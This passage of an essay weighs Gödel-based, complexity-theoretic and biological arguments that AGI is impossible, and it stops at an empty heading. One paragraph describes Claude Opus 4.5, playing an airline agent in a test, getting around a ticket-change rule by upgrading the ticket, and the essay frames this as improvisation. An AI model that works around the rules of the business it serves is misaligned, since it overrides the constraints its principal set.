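Landgrebe and Smith's survey of existing mathematics can't rule out a method nobody has thought of yet, but a proof could. Other critics of AI have offered two. The older one uses a theorem in logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and is meant to show that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. The newer one, from 2024, is meant to show that even if the mind is a kind of computer, nobody could feasibly match it by training a program on human behaviour.

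### A true statement that a system cannot prove

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a computer to check any proof written in it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

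Gödel gave each formula and each proof a number, which let him write a sentence about numbers that in effect means "this system has no proof of this sentence". A program like the one in the halting problem shows the same thing more simply. Let *F* be a consistent system that can reason about programs. Now write a program, *D*, that goes through *F*'s proofs one at a time, looking for a proof that *D* never stops. If it finds one, it stops. (Programmers have a standard trick for letting a program refer to its own text.)

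- Suppose *F* contains a proof that *D* never stops. Then *D* will eventually reach that proof and stop.
- In that case *F* can also prove that *D* stops, by setting out *D*'s run step by step.
- *F* has now proved two opposite statements, so it is inconsistent, contrary to what we assumed.

So *F* contains no proof that *D* never stops. *D* therefore searches forever, which means "*D* never stops" is, like Gödel's own sentence, true but unprovable in *F*. Logicians call such a statement a Gödel sentence of *F*. Someone could add it to *F* as an axiom, but the enlarged system would have a new Gödel sentence.

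### Whether a person can outdo every machine

The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that the theorem shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine, *F*, can prove exactly those mathematical statements that some person can establish.
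2. *F* is consistent.
3. So *F* can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
4. The person can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the person can establish something that *F* can't, which contradicts the first step.

The same argument applies to any machine *F*, so Lucas and Penrose conclude that the person is not equivalent to any machine. Penrose still places the mind within science. According to *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), Penrose thinks human thought may well be a computational process in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out.

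The problem is in the fourth step. The reasoning about *D* proves only that if *F* is consistent, *D* never stops. *F* can prove this conditional too, because every line of the reasoning is ordinary mathematics about programs. To go further than *F* and conclude that *D* never stops, the person has to know that *F* is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, *F* can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Such a proof, combined with the conditional, would let *F* prove that *D* never stops, which would make *F* inconsistent.

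People sometimes have good grounds for believing that a system is consistent, and hardly anyone doubts that ordinary arithmetic is. But the *F* in the argument has to match everything the person can establish, so it would be far more powerful than ordinary arithmetic, and its program might be as long and unreadable as the weights of a neural network. A mathematician given this program would have no obvious way to tell whether *F* was consistent.

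Experts have been wrong about whether much shorter systems are consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years trying to derive arithmetic from axioms he found convincing. In 1902, while the second volume of his work was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that the axioms were inconsistent. They allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and that set is a member of itself if and only if it isn't.

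In 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew the more modest conclusion from Gödel's theorem that a person could be a machine without being able to find out which one. That would limit self-knowledge, but it would not rule out the mind being a computer or engineers building another.

Penrose tried to avoid the problem in *Shadows of the Mind*. Very roughly, he asks a person to suppose "I am *F*" and adds a second assumption, the person's confidence that their own mathematical reasoning is sound. He derives a contradiction and concludes that the person is not *F*. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, replied in 1995 that the second assumption is at fault, because supposing that people can know their own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not they are machines.

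### Turing's answer

Alan Turing had replied to an argument of this kind in 1950, eleven years before Lucas published his. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test, he discusses "the mathematical objection". He imagines giving a machine the full description of another machine and asking whether that second machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. For some descriptions, the first machine will either answer wrongly or never answer.

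Turing accepts that every particular machine has such limits. He says people have asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has none. People often give wrong answers themselves, so he doesn't think they should be very pleased when a machine gives one. He adds that someone who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has outdone only that machine, not all machines at once. For any given machine there may be cleverer people, and there may also be other machines cleverer than those people.

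In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested a sentence that poses roughly the same problem for Lucas as a Gödel sentence does for a machine: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it's true and say so, but nobody would infer from this that Lucas is less intelligent than they are.

Lucas replied to the point about errors that people shouldn't be treated as inconsistent machines. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent formal system can prove even 0 = 1. People don't believe everything, and when they notice a contradiction, they give something up. But a program can also check a new claim for conflicts with its earlier ones and withdraw whichever is least well supported. The claims it holds at any moment are not the theorems of a fixed consistent system, so the argument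 from Gödel's theorem doesn't directly apply to them. Turing made much the same point in a 1947 lecture. The theorems limit machines that never make mistakes, and he thought a machine had to be allowed mistakes if it was to be intelligent.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he claimed to have established only that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both.

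The problems Gödel had in mind concern whether equations have whole-number solutions. For example, *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 2. Some far more complicated equation might have no such solution, even though humans could never find a convincing proof of this. Gödel doubted that such problems exist, so he favoured the first alternative, that the mind is not a machine, but he didn't think his theorem proved it. Anyone who accepts that humans may never be able to prove some mathematical truths can accept the disjunction and still hold that the mind is a machine.

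Even the disjunction is about idealised mathematicians who have unlimited time and make no mistakes. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) calls Gödel's version non-rigorous and credits the logician William Reinhardt with a rigorously proved version. The paper also says that mathematicians such as Turing and Solomon Feferman were right not to claim that any theorem then known proved the same about people who make mistakes. It compares the difference between idealised mathematics and real mathematicians to the difference between chess and chess players.

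### Mathematical insight and ordinary competence

Even if the Lucas-Penrose argument worked, it would show only that no machine can match human mathematicians at recognising certain truths. Under Landgrebe and Smith's definition, an AGI must cope with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. Most people do this for a lifetime without ever assessing a Gödel sentence, and a machine that couldn't establish its own Gödel sentence might still teach a class, run a business or treat patients.

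Legg and Hutter said that a limit on machines would count against AGI if humans exceeded it in a way that made a practical difference. The Gödel argument proposes a limit that humans exceed, but not one that makes a practical difference. Penrose would answer that seeing the truth of a mathematical statement is a clear example of understanding in general, so if the example is uncomputable, ordinary understanding probably is too. This extrapolates from one unusual skill and doesn't follow from the theorem. Even if human understanding were uncomputable, a machine might get the same practical results by other means. GPT-6 Astra wrote its proofs of Erdős's conjectures in Lean, whose underlying logic also has a Gödel sentence if that logic is consistent. This didn't stop Astra from settling problems that specialists had failed to solve.

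### The problem facing Dr. Ingenia

The newer argument can't fail in the same way, because it doesn't require that people can do anything uncomputable. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that thinking is a form of computation and that some program would behave just as people do. But they claim that no one can use machine learning to find that program, or even a rough approximation of it, in a feasible amount of time.

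They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example is a pair, a situation and something a person might do in it. She wants a program that gives human-like responses. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

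The symbols mean the following:

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* binary digits and drawn at random from the distribution of human examples.
- *A*(*s*) is the program's response to that situation.
- *B* is the set of all possible responses, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might give in situation *s*.
- |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the chance that a response picked blindly would be human-like.
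- *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat blind guessing. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

This is a weak requirement. If every response is yes or no, and only one is human-like in each situation, blind guessing is right half the time. If situations are 100 digits long and the margin is 1/*n*², a program that is right 50.01% of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed reliably, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink too fast as situations get longer.

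Van Rooij and colleagues also give her data with no errors or irrelevant material. They let her use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and guarantee that a suitable program exists. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so van Rooij and colleagues reason that if her problem is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard. Their result, which they call the Ingenia theorem, is that her problem is intractable.

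### Hardness in the worst case

"Intractable" here means NP-hard, a term from the study of how much work it takes to solve problems. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives sudoku as an example of a problem that seems harder to solve than to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

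Nobody has proved that such a method can't exist. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, and *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) notes that it is one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. The Ingenia theorem depends on a slightly stronger version of that belief, which also covers methods that make random choices.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. It means that, if the usual belief is right, no method is both fast and correct for every instance of the problem. Many instances may still be easy. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, in which one has to find out whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Take a dinner party with three conditions:

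- Ann or Bob comes.
- Ann stays away or Bob comes.
- Bob stays away or Carol comes.

If Bob stays away, the first condition means that Ann must come, but then the second means that Bob must come too. So Bob has to come, and by the third condition so does Carol. When every condition offers two options, ruling out one forces the other, and a computer can follow these chains quickly even with thousands of guests. This special case, 2-SAT, is in P. With three options in a condition, ruling out one leaves two, and the number of combinations can grow very quickly. SAT in general is NP-hard, but that doesn't determine whether the seating for a particular party is difficult to work out.

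### How the proof works

Van Rooij and colleagues don't prove that Dr. Ingenia's problem is hard from scratch. They start from a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved to be hard in 2022, and which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. It has no special connection with human thought. The solver gets random examples, each a string of *n* binary digits with a label of 0 or 1, along with a size limit *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

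1. Some fast program of size *k* or less predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of size *k* or less predicts the labels with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to say which. In the second case, the possible advantage over guessing is tiny. With *n* = 10,000 and *c* = ½, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, less than one part in 10³⁰. A margin of 1/*n*² would be much larger, at one part in 100 million.

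Perfect predictability can be hard to tell from almost none, and ciphers help show why. Suppose a short program produces the labels using a secret key of 128 binary digits. Anyone with the key could predict every label, but to everyone else the labels would look like coin tosses. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need hundreds of times the age of the universe to try them all.

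The proof then shows that anyone who could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

- Suppose that a fast learning method, *M*, solves AI-by-Learning.
- Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
- Run *M* on the examples to get a program, and test that program on fresh examples.
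- Do this many times and keep the program with the best score. If *M* succeeds in only one attempt in 100, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is below 1%.
- If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the first case a good program exists, so *M* will very probably find one that beats guessing. In the second, no such program exists. The answer will therefore almost always be right. But Hirahara proved, on the usual assumptions, that no fast method can tell the two cases apart this reliably, so *M* can't exist. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

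### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that because companies build their systems in a limited time, those systems can't have solved an intractable problem and must fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. They call the systems "decoys". They attribute the apparent success of chatbots to weak tests, and cite studies in which a system that had seemed human-like behaved quite differently from people when researchers examined it more rigorously. In their view, anyone who finds an AI system very human-like isn't testing it critically enough.

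They also apply this to separate abilities such as language and reasoning. If engineers could quickly build good models of each part of human thought and quickly combine them, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out. So building some of the parts, or combining them, must be intractable.

If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out any feasible way to learn a program that does noticeably better than blind guessing once situations get long. This is much stronger than van Rooij and colleagues' statement that AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations. There are about 10³⁰ situations of 100 binary digits, so even a system that made one mistake in a million would be wrong in about 10²⁴ of them. A blind guess at a reply of 100 letters would practically never be English, let alone relevant, yet chatbots produce relevant English most of the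 time, in response to prompts thousands of words long. No finite record can strictly refute a claim about what happens as *n* grows without limit, but the chatbots' record is a reason to check whether the theorem is about human behaviour at all.

### Arbitrary data in place of human data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that it isn't. Guerzhoy first shows that the proof must contain an error. The proof refers to people only in the label on the data, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, and every step would work as before. The conclusion would then be that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012.

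Guerzhoy adds an example that is certainly easy, deciding whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same substitution would "prove" that this is unlearnable too. The example answers the possible objection that image classification really is intractable and engineers were just lucky.

He says the error is using one symbol, *D*, for two different distributions. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia's problem, *D* is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the reduction, *D* is whatever distribution comes with the instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof assumes a method *M* that can learn from human data, then runs it on this other data, where there is no reason to expect it to work. For example, a method that is excellent at learning how people talk might be useless for breaking ciphers.

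The proof does work if *M* has to learn from any distribution that a fast program can generate, and the appendix to the 2024 paper requires *M* to work "regardless of the distribution". But then AI-by-Learning has the wrong name, because the task is to learn any efficiently computable pattern from examples. Its intractability is unsurprising, because computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some patterns are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

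Human behaviour has structure, so a proof that learning from arbitrary data is hard does not show that learning from human data is hard. Guerzhoy points out that natural images have a layered structure, and that the rules of chess forbid nearly every conceivable move, so anyone predicting a human player's move can rule those out in advance. Similarly, SAT, the general problem of satisfying a set of logical constraints, is NP-hard, but planning a particular dinner party might only require solving 2-SAT, a special case that can be solved efficiently.

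The definition of intractability makes this mistake easy to see. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves as people do. If only human data mattered, a "method" that ignored the examples and printed that program would solve the problem immediately. Nobody knows the program, so this doesn't help engineers. But it shows that the formal result depends on requiring one method to work for a huge variety of distributions, while engineers who want an AGI need a method to work only for the distribution of human data.

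The error also undermines the claim that the real task is at least as hard as the one in the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's job easier by giving her perfect data, but they may also have made it much harder by requiring her to learn from arbitrary distributions. Nobody has shown that, with both changes, her problem is easier than the one real engineers face.

### Three barriers to a repair

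Guerzhoy doesn't claim that the proof is beyond repair, but he describes three things that stand in the way.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because you can't prove that a hard problem reduces to learning from human data without saying exactly what human data are like. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has attached importance to the restriction that a fast program can generate the data, but this isn't enough, since it still allows data full of gibberish that no person would produce. One could try to show that human behaviour is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy says this would be a very interesting result, but the 2024 paper doesn't contain it.

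A defender could also look for some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps the data include the results of arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy doubts that they do. People can't hold much in their heads, so they work through long procedures on paper. If the data include this working, the procedure may become easy to learn, but if someone removes it, the problem may become unlearnable for a trivial reason. For instance, if a person encrypts messages with a one-time pad (a list of random digits used once and then destroyed), no one can predict the encrypted messages without seeing the pad, but we learn nothing interesting about intelligence from that. Many of the complicated algorithms that people carry out are also published as computer code, which a learner could find in its training data.

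The last barrier is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preferences. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner needs them. The kind of image-recognition network that succeeded in 2012 applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A proof that AGI is unlearnable would have to show that no learner has a bias that suits human behaviour.

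There is some reason to think such a bias exists. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a child is a computer that comes to behave like a human within a few years, partly by watching and listening to other people. But the child starts with a brain shaped by evolution and also learns by acting on the world, which Dr. Ingenia's programs can't do. The child's success therefore doesn't show that an engineer could find a suitable bias, or that examples alone would be enough. It does make it hard to maintain that human behaviour is as unlearnable as a cipher for every possible learner.

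In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy makes a related point about evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is an intractable problem, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt the usual belief that P does not equal NP than accept such a coincidence. It seems more natural to think that the problem was never intractable in the relevant sense, because evolution didn't have to solve the worst case.

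Complexity theory is still relevant to AI. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, asserts that the theory has no practical bearing on what AI or humans can do, because its results are mainly about fully general solutions. That goes too far, since people rely on the hardness of certain problems whenever they send a credit card number over the internet. *Respect the P v NP Problem* is more accurate in saying that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people once expected only if P equalled NP, while codes have remained unbreakable. This is roughly what one would expect if learning works well on data with helpful structure and fails on data designed to have none.

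Guerzhoy also concedes that he hasn't proved that learning from human data is tractable. It may be intractable for some reason that no one has found, and people may never discover a good enough bias. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. This lack of proof is reason enough to reject claims that AGI must arrive if companies simply carry on, so van Rooij and colleagues are right to reject them, even without the Ingenia theorem.

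### The restatement of 2026

Van Rooij and her colleagues have at times stated the result more carefully. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, reported that she presented it in a talk as a theorem about learning "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers always make additional assumptions when they choose a type of network, so this wording is easier to reconcile with Guerzhoy's third barrier than the claim that AGI is intractable.

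In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They warn psychologists against using AI systems as substitutes for human participants or as theories of the mind. Some of this advice doesn't depend on the theorem. For example, they compare a system that predicts behaviour to a tide table, which predicts high water accurately without explaining it. People had such tables long before they knew that the moon's gravity causes tides.

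The review also repeats that training AI systems up to human-level cognition is intractable, and says the 2024 paper showed this. In the preprint, van Rooij and Guest wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour reliably. The published version changes this to "cannot realistically" and limits the claim to doing so across all domains. Van Rooij is less guarded in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, the announcement of the review by their university, Radboud, where she says that AI systems can never be trained to a human level and won't even get close, however many resources companies use.

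The review doesn't cite Guerzhoy's critique, although it had been public since 2024 and has now appeared in the same journal as the original proof. A footnote in the preprint comes closest to answering it. There, van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" but say that the theorem concerns performance across all domains. They might therefore reply to the ImageNet example that sorting photographs, unlike human thought, is a narrow task.

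The proof doesn't use this distinction, though the distinction is reasonable and a wider range of situations may well be harder to learn. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the response to each string is a single binary digit, and nothing in the reduction measures how many domains the strings come from. If breadth makes human behaviour unlearnable, van Rooij and Guest need a new proof that depends on breadth, and it would have to start from a description of human behaviour that nobody has yet given.

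## The argument that intelligence needs a living organism

A child learns with a living body that has to eat and avoid harm. A program that learns from examples has no such body, and some biologists and philosophers think this difference rules out AGI. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A generally intelligent agent has to choose its own goals and find new ways of reaching them.
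2. Organisms can do this because they maintain themselves, so some things are good or bad for them.
3. Nobody can list in advance all the uses that an agent might find for an object.
4. An algorithm works only within a set of possibilities fixed in advance.
5. So no algorithm can find genuinely new uses for things, and no algorithm is generally intelligent.

They accept that algorithms may become powerful and have quite general abilities, and they leave open whether engineers could build an AGI out of living cells. They also count setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, though the usual definition of AGI doesn't include it.

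The second premise comes from biology. A living cell makes its own parts. Its enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions without being consumed, help make the cell's other molecules, including more enzymes. If this cycle stops, the cell dies, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) contrast the cell with a candle flame, which keeps itself going for a while but doesn't make its own parts. Roli and colleagues say that even a bacterium "chooses" between actions, since its response depends partly on its internal organisation. They don't think this kind of choice requires consciousness.

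### Screwdrivers and engine blocks

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for what an animal's surroundings offer it, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. Affordances depend on the animal as well as the object, since a step that an adult climbs easily may stop a baby.

A screwdriver is for turning screws, but people also use one to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. These uses depend on different properties, such as the stiffness of the shaft or the thickness of the handle. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list every use beforehand, because new uses depend on goals and objects that don't exist yet. In 1900, for example, nobody could have listed prising the battery out of a phone. Roli and colleagues don't claim that the number of uses is infinite.

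They add that one use of an object doesn't follow from another. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and someone could also crack a coconut on one of its corners. From the first use, a planning program can infer that the block is heavy, but not that it has hard corners. They say the program could work out the second use only if it already knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable.

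They don't think a body would help. A robot that bumped into the block might discover that it is hard and sharp and that it slides to the left, but wouldn't know which discovery mattered. Cracking the coconut may also take several steps, none of which looks like progress until the last. Suppose there are three steps, and only one action in 100 is right at each. A robot that chose at random and couldn't recognise progress would need about a million three-step attempts on average. One that could recognise each correct step would need about 300 actions.

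### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a technical version of this difficulty, the frame problem. Suppose a program has one rule for what painting does to an object's colour and another for what moving does to its position. It paints a red box blue, then moves it from the house to the garden. It can't deduce that the box is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that writing a rule for every such non-effect takes almost *M* × *N* rules for *M* actions and *N* properties. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules.

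Logicians have more or less solved this version. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter found a way to use one rule for each property. For example, a box is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action didn't paint it another colour. Each rule covers all 100 actions, so 1,000 rules are enough.

Philosophers took up the broader problem of how an agent can act on what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, imagines a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out all the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts the side effects into relevant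 and irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still setting aside thousands of irrelevant ones.

People don't usually have this trouble. Someone making a midnight snack doesn't consider whether mayonnaise will dissolve the knife. Dennett thinks that explaining how people avoid the trouble is everyone's problem, and that AI researchers deserve credit for discovering the problem.

What is relevant also depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now clear. A designer could write down what is relevant in each context, but the robot would still have to notice the relevant features to recognise the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

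### Dreyfus on rules and skill

Dreyfus began criticising AI in 1965, when most researchers in the field wrote their programs' rules and symbols by hand. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attributed their confidence to four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works with on-off signals, as a digital computer does.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind applies rules to pieces of information.
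- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can describe all intelligent behaviour, whether or not people actually follow those rules.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts whose meaning doesn't depend on context.

Dreyfus rejected all four. He thought that people cope with everyday life mostly through skill, and that being skilled doesn't consist of following rules. With his brother Stuart, he argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that beginners follow rules and experts stop needing them. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor recommends, while an experienced driver does it by feel. The brothers describe an informal experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers read to him at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.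 This suggests that he wasn't consciously calculating his moves, but it doesn't rule out fast unconscious calculation.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to trained networks. Their units pass on graded numbers, nobody writes down the rules of the skill, and a language model's treatment of a word depends on the words around it. A network still runs by exact arithmetic, but the arithmetic isn't a set of rules for driving or conversation. If anything, trained networks support Dreyfus's view that a skill needn't start from explicit rules. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* attributes to him the further conclusion that computers may "know that" but will never "know how", and trained networks count against this conclusion.

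In a new introduction to his book in 1992, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escaped many of his earlier objections, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and people notice those that matter to creatures with human bodies and needs. He thought a network might have to share those needs to learn in the same way. In effect, he was arguing that only a humanlike life provides the right inductive bias, or tendency to favour some patterns over others. But language models may acquire some of that bias from text written by people with bodies and needs.

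According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think the frame problem also arises for networks. Tests of language models have given mixed results. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) posed the frame problem to models in ordinary language, and several commercial models scored consistently high. But a model might discuss the problem well and still forget the spoon in the cup. *ProRAC* (2025) found the old kinds of errors in how models reason about actions, such as mistakes about what an action leaves unchanged or changes indirectly. It used models from 2024, including DeepSeek-V3, so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

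### Relevance in a large world

Jaeger and colleagues extend Dreyfus's regress argument to all algorithms. They argue that algorithms operate in a "small world" where every problem is well defined, while organisms live in a "large world" where clues are scarce and ambiguous and nobody can list everything that might matter. An organism turns a vague situation into a definite problem by picking out what matters. Jaeger and colleagues call this process "relevance realisation".

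Different properties of water matter to different swimmers. A paramecium is a single cell, so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices this thickness and benefits instead from a streamlined body.

Their argument against algorithms is roughly this:

1. Before an agent can use any method to solve a problem, it has to pick out the relevant features of its situation.
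2. If it uses an algorithm for that, something has to determine which features the algorithm will consider.
3. That is another problem of relevance, so the regress never ends.
4. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so they don't do it by an algorithm alone.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realisation, but not that they can capture all of it. They say that staying alive gives an organism its basic standard for what matters, and that its goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another. For example, a bacterium may find food and poison in the same place, and moving away changes both what it can reach and what it needs next. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger still sees the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

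The regress is a problem only if an agent must work out what is relevant in a separate step of reasoning before it does anything else. Pupils narrow in bright light without any earlier decision that light matters. Evolution built that response into the body, and training can build responses into a network.

Language models, for example, use a step called attention, which gives each earlier word in the text a score. The model raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the resulting weights add up to 1. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the first word has by far the most influence at that step. Training has already shaped how the model calculates the scores, so it doesn't need another algorithm to decide what is relevant, and there is no infinite regress. The model may still give the wrong words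 too much weight, just as people may notice the wrong things.

### What a fixed program can do

Roli and colleagues compare a program to a box of Lego bricks. The bricks fit together in a huge number of ways, but someone with scissors and sticky tape can make things that are not on any list of those combinations.

A program's possible outputs are fixed in advance, but this needn't limit it much. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different texts of 100 tokens. If the tokens can spell any word, these texts include instructions for cutting up Lego and every use of a screwdriver that anyone will ever describe at that length. The difficulty is finding the useful texts, which is the problem of relevance again.

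Roli and colleagues go further and conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not computable. This doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can list the behaviour in advance, since a computer will be able to print next year's headlines even though nobody can list them now. Suppose someone recorded every nerve signal entering and leaving a person's brain, to some finite accuracy. In a life of limited length, only a finite number of such histories are possible, so a finite table could give a response to each. The table would be far too large to build, like Block's table of conversations, but it would be computable. Roli and colleagues could object that nerve signals leave out what a situation means to the person, but their conclusion is about behaviour rather than meaning.

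They acknowledge that neural networks find patterns no programmer listed, but answer that these patterns are still implicit in the network's design, its training data and the measure of success its designers chose. But one could equally say that everything a child will learn is implicit in its genes, senses and surroundings. If "implicit" is that broad, being confined to implicit possibilities is no handicap. If it covers only what the designers had in mind, the fourth premise is false of trained networks.

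Roli and colleagues also write that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, and that none of its actions come from the "historicity" of its internal organisation. A reply in the forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* points out that language models contain plenty of history, in their learned weights and the text they are processing. Two copies of a network that were trained differently can respond differently to the same input. Unlike either copy, an organism has built and maintained itself, but this doesn't show that its behaviour is more flexible.

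### Improvised uses in practice

Some evidence about improvisation comes from robots. In 2023, Mengdi Xu and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the objects around a robot and a set of movements the robot could make. The model wrote plans in which a four-legged robot used a surfboard as a bridge between two sofas, or pushed a box into place as a step. The researchers chose the objects and movements, but the model had to work out how to use them.

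In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. This is better evidence that the robots can cope with new places than that they can find new uses for objects, since people normally put dishes in a sink. The results also fall well short of the jury-rigging Roli and colleagues describe, in which someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.

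Software agents, which are language models that operate other programs, can improvise with rules. In November 2025, Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 played an airline's customer service agent. A customer wanted to change a flight on a basic ticket, which the airline didn't allow. The test's designers expected the model to refuse, but it found that it could upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. The test counted this as a failure because its designers hadn't anticipated it. Anthropic chose this example to advertise its product, so we can't infer from it how often models do this. The ARC-AGI-3 games provide more systematic evidence, since GPT-6 Astra did well at them without being told what anything in them was for.

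Roli and colleagues could reply that these machines only drew conclusions from information they already had. They write that when their coconut robot uses an opportunity already contained in its program, this "does not really count" as a discovery. But a human agent who found the same loophole would also have inferred it from the airline's rules. Roli and colleagues also mention crows that use tools to solve problems in several steps, but they don't show that the crows went beyond what they could infer from their experience and abilities. If nothing an agent could infer counts as new, it is unclear whether people or crows ever find a new use either.

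*A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance* (2022) suggests why one use of an object needn't follow from another. A new shape can serve an old purpose, so a machine should represent what objects can do as well as which category they belong to. A robot that knows an engine block is heavy and has hard corners can work out both uses from those properties, without deriving one from the other. It may have to discover the properties first, as people do.

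### Whose goals matter

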